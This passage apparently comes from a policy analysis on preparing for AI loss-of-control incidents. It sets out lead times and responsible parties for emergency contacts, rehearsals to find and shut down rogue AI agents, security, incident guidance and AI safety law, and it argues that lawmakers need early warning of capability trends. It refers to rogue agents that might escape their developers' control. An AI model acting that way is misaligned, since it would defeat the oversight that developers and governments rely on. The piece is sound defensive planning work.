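| Preparation | Time needed | Basis for the time | Who would order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts who can answer day and night at each developer and agency | A few weeks | Guess | The emergency agency |
| Rehearsals for finding and shutting down rogue AI agents | One to three months | Guess | The developer's chief executive, or a regulator with the power to require it |
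| An outside assessment of the pace inside a developer | About three months | METR's ran from 12 August to publication on 5 November | The developer now; a regulator if the law allowed it |
| National guidance on responding to AI incidents | About nine months | China issued a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025 | A government standards body |
| Security that could stop well-funded thieves | A year or more | Guess | The developer, ideally to a government standard |
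| A new law on AI safety | About a year | SB 53, from its introduction to taking effect | The legislature |

Rehearsals should concentrate on the accidents that would be hardest to stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by how many people they harm, how badly they harm them, and how difficult they are to interrupt. A developer that has practised cutting off its own agents may be able to stop a small incident from growing.

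In the earlier invented example, a model could cross the threshold in as little as 8.6 months. The first three preparations could be ready by then, and the contacts cost so little that there is no reason to wait. If work began now, national guidance would be slightly late and stronger security would be several months late. An agency could start on the guidance immediately, but a developer would have to pay for the security, so the same alert should list the guidance as the agency's job and the security as the developer's.

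Responsibility for a pause is harder to assign. A developer can pause its own training at any time, but Anthropic has said it can't follow its most demanding recommendations alone. Only governments, or the leading companies acting together, could slow the whole industry, and a government would probably need a law first.

If passing that law took a year and setting up an agency to enforce it took another six months, lawmakers would need 18 months' notice. Capabilities that double every 3.6 months would double five times in that period, so lawmakers would have had to start when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, or 1/32 of the threshold, instead of the present 32 hours. Lawmakers are the slowest to act, so they need to hear about the trend first, when the evidence for it is weakest.
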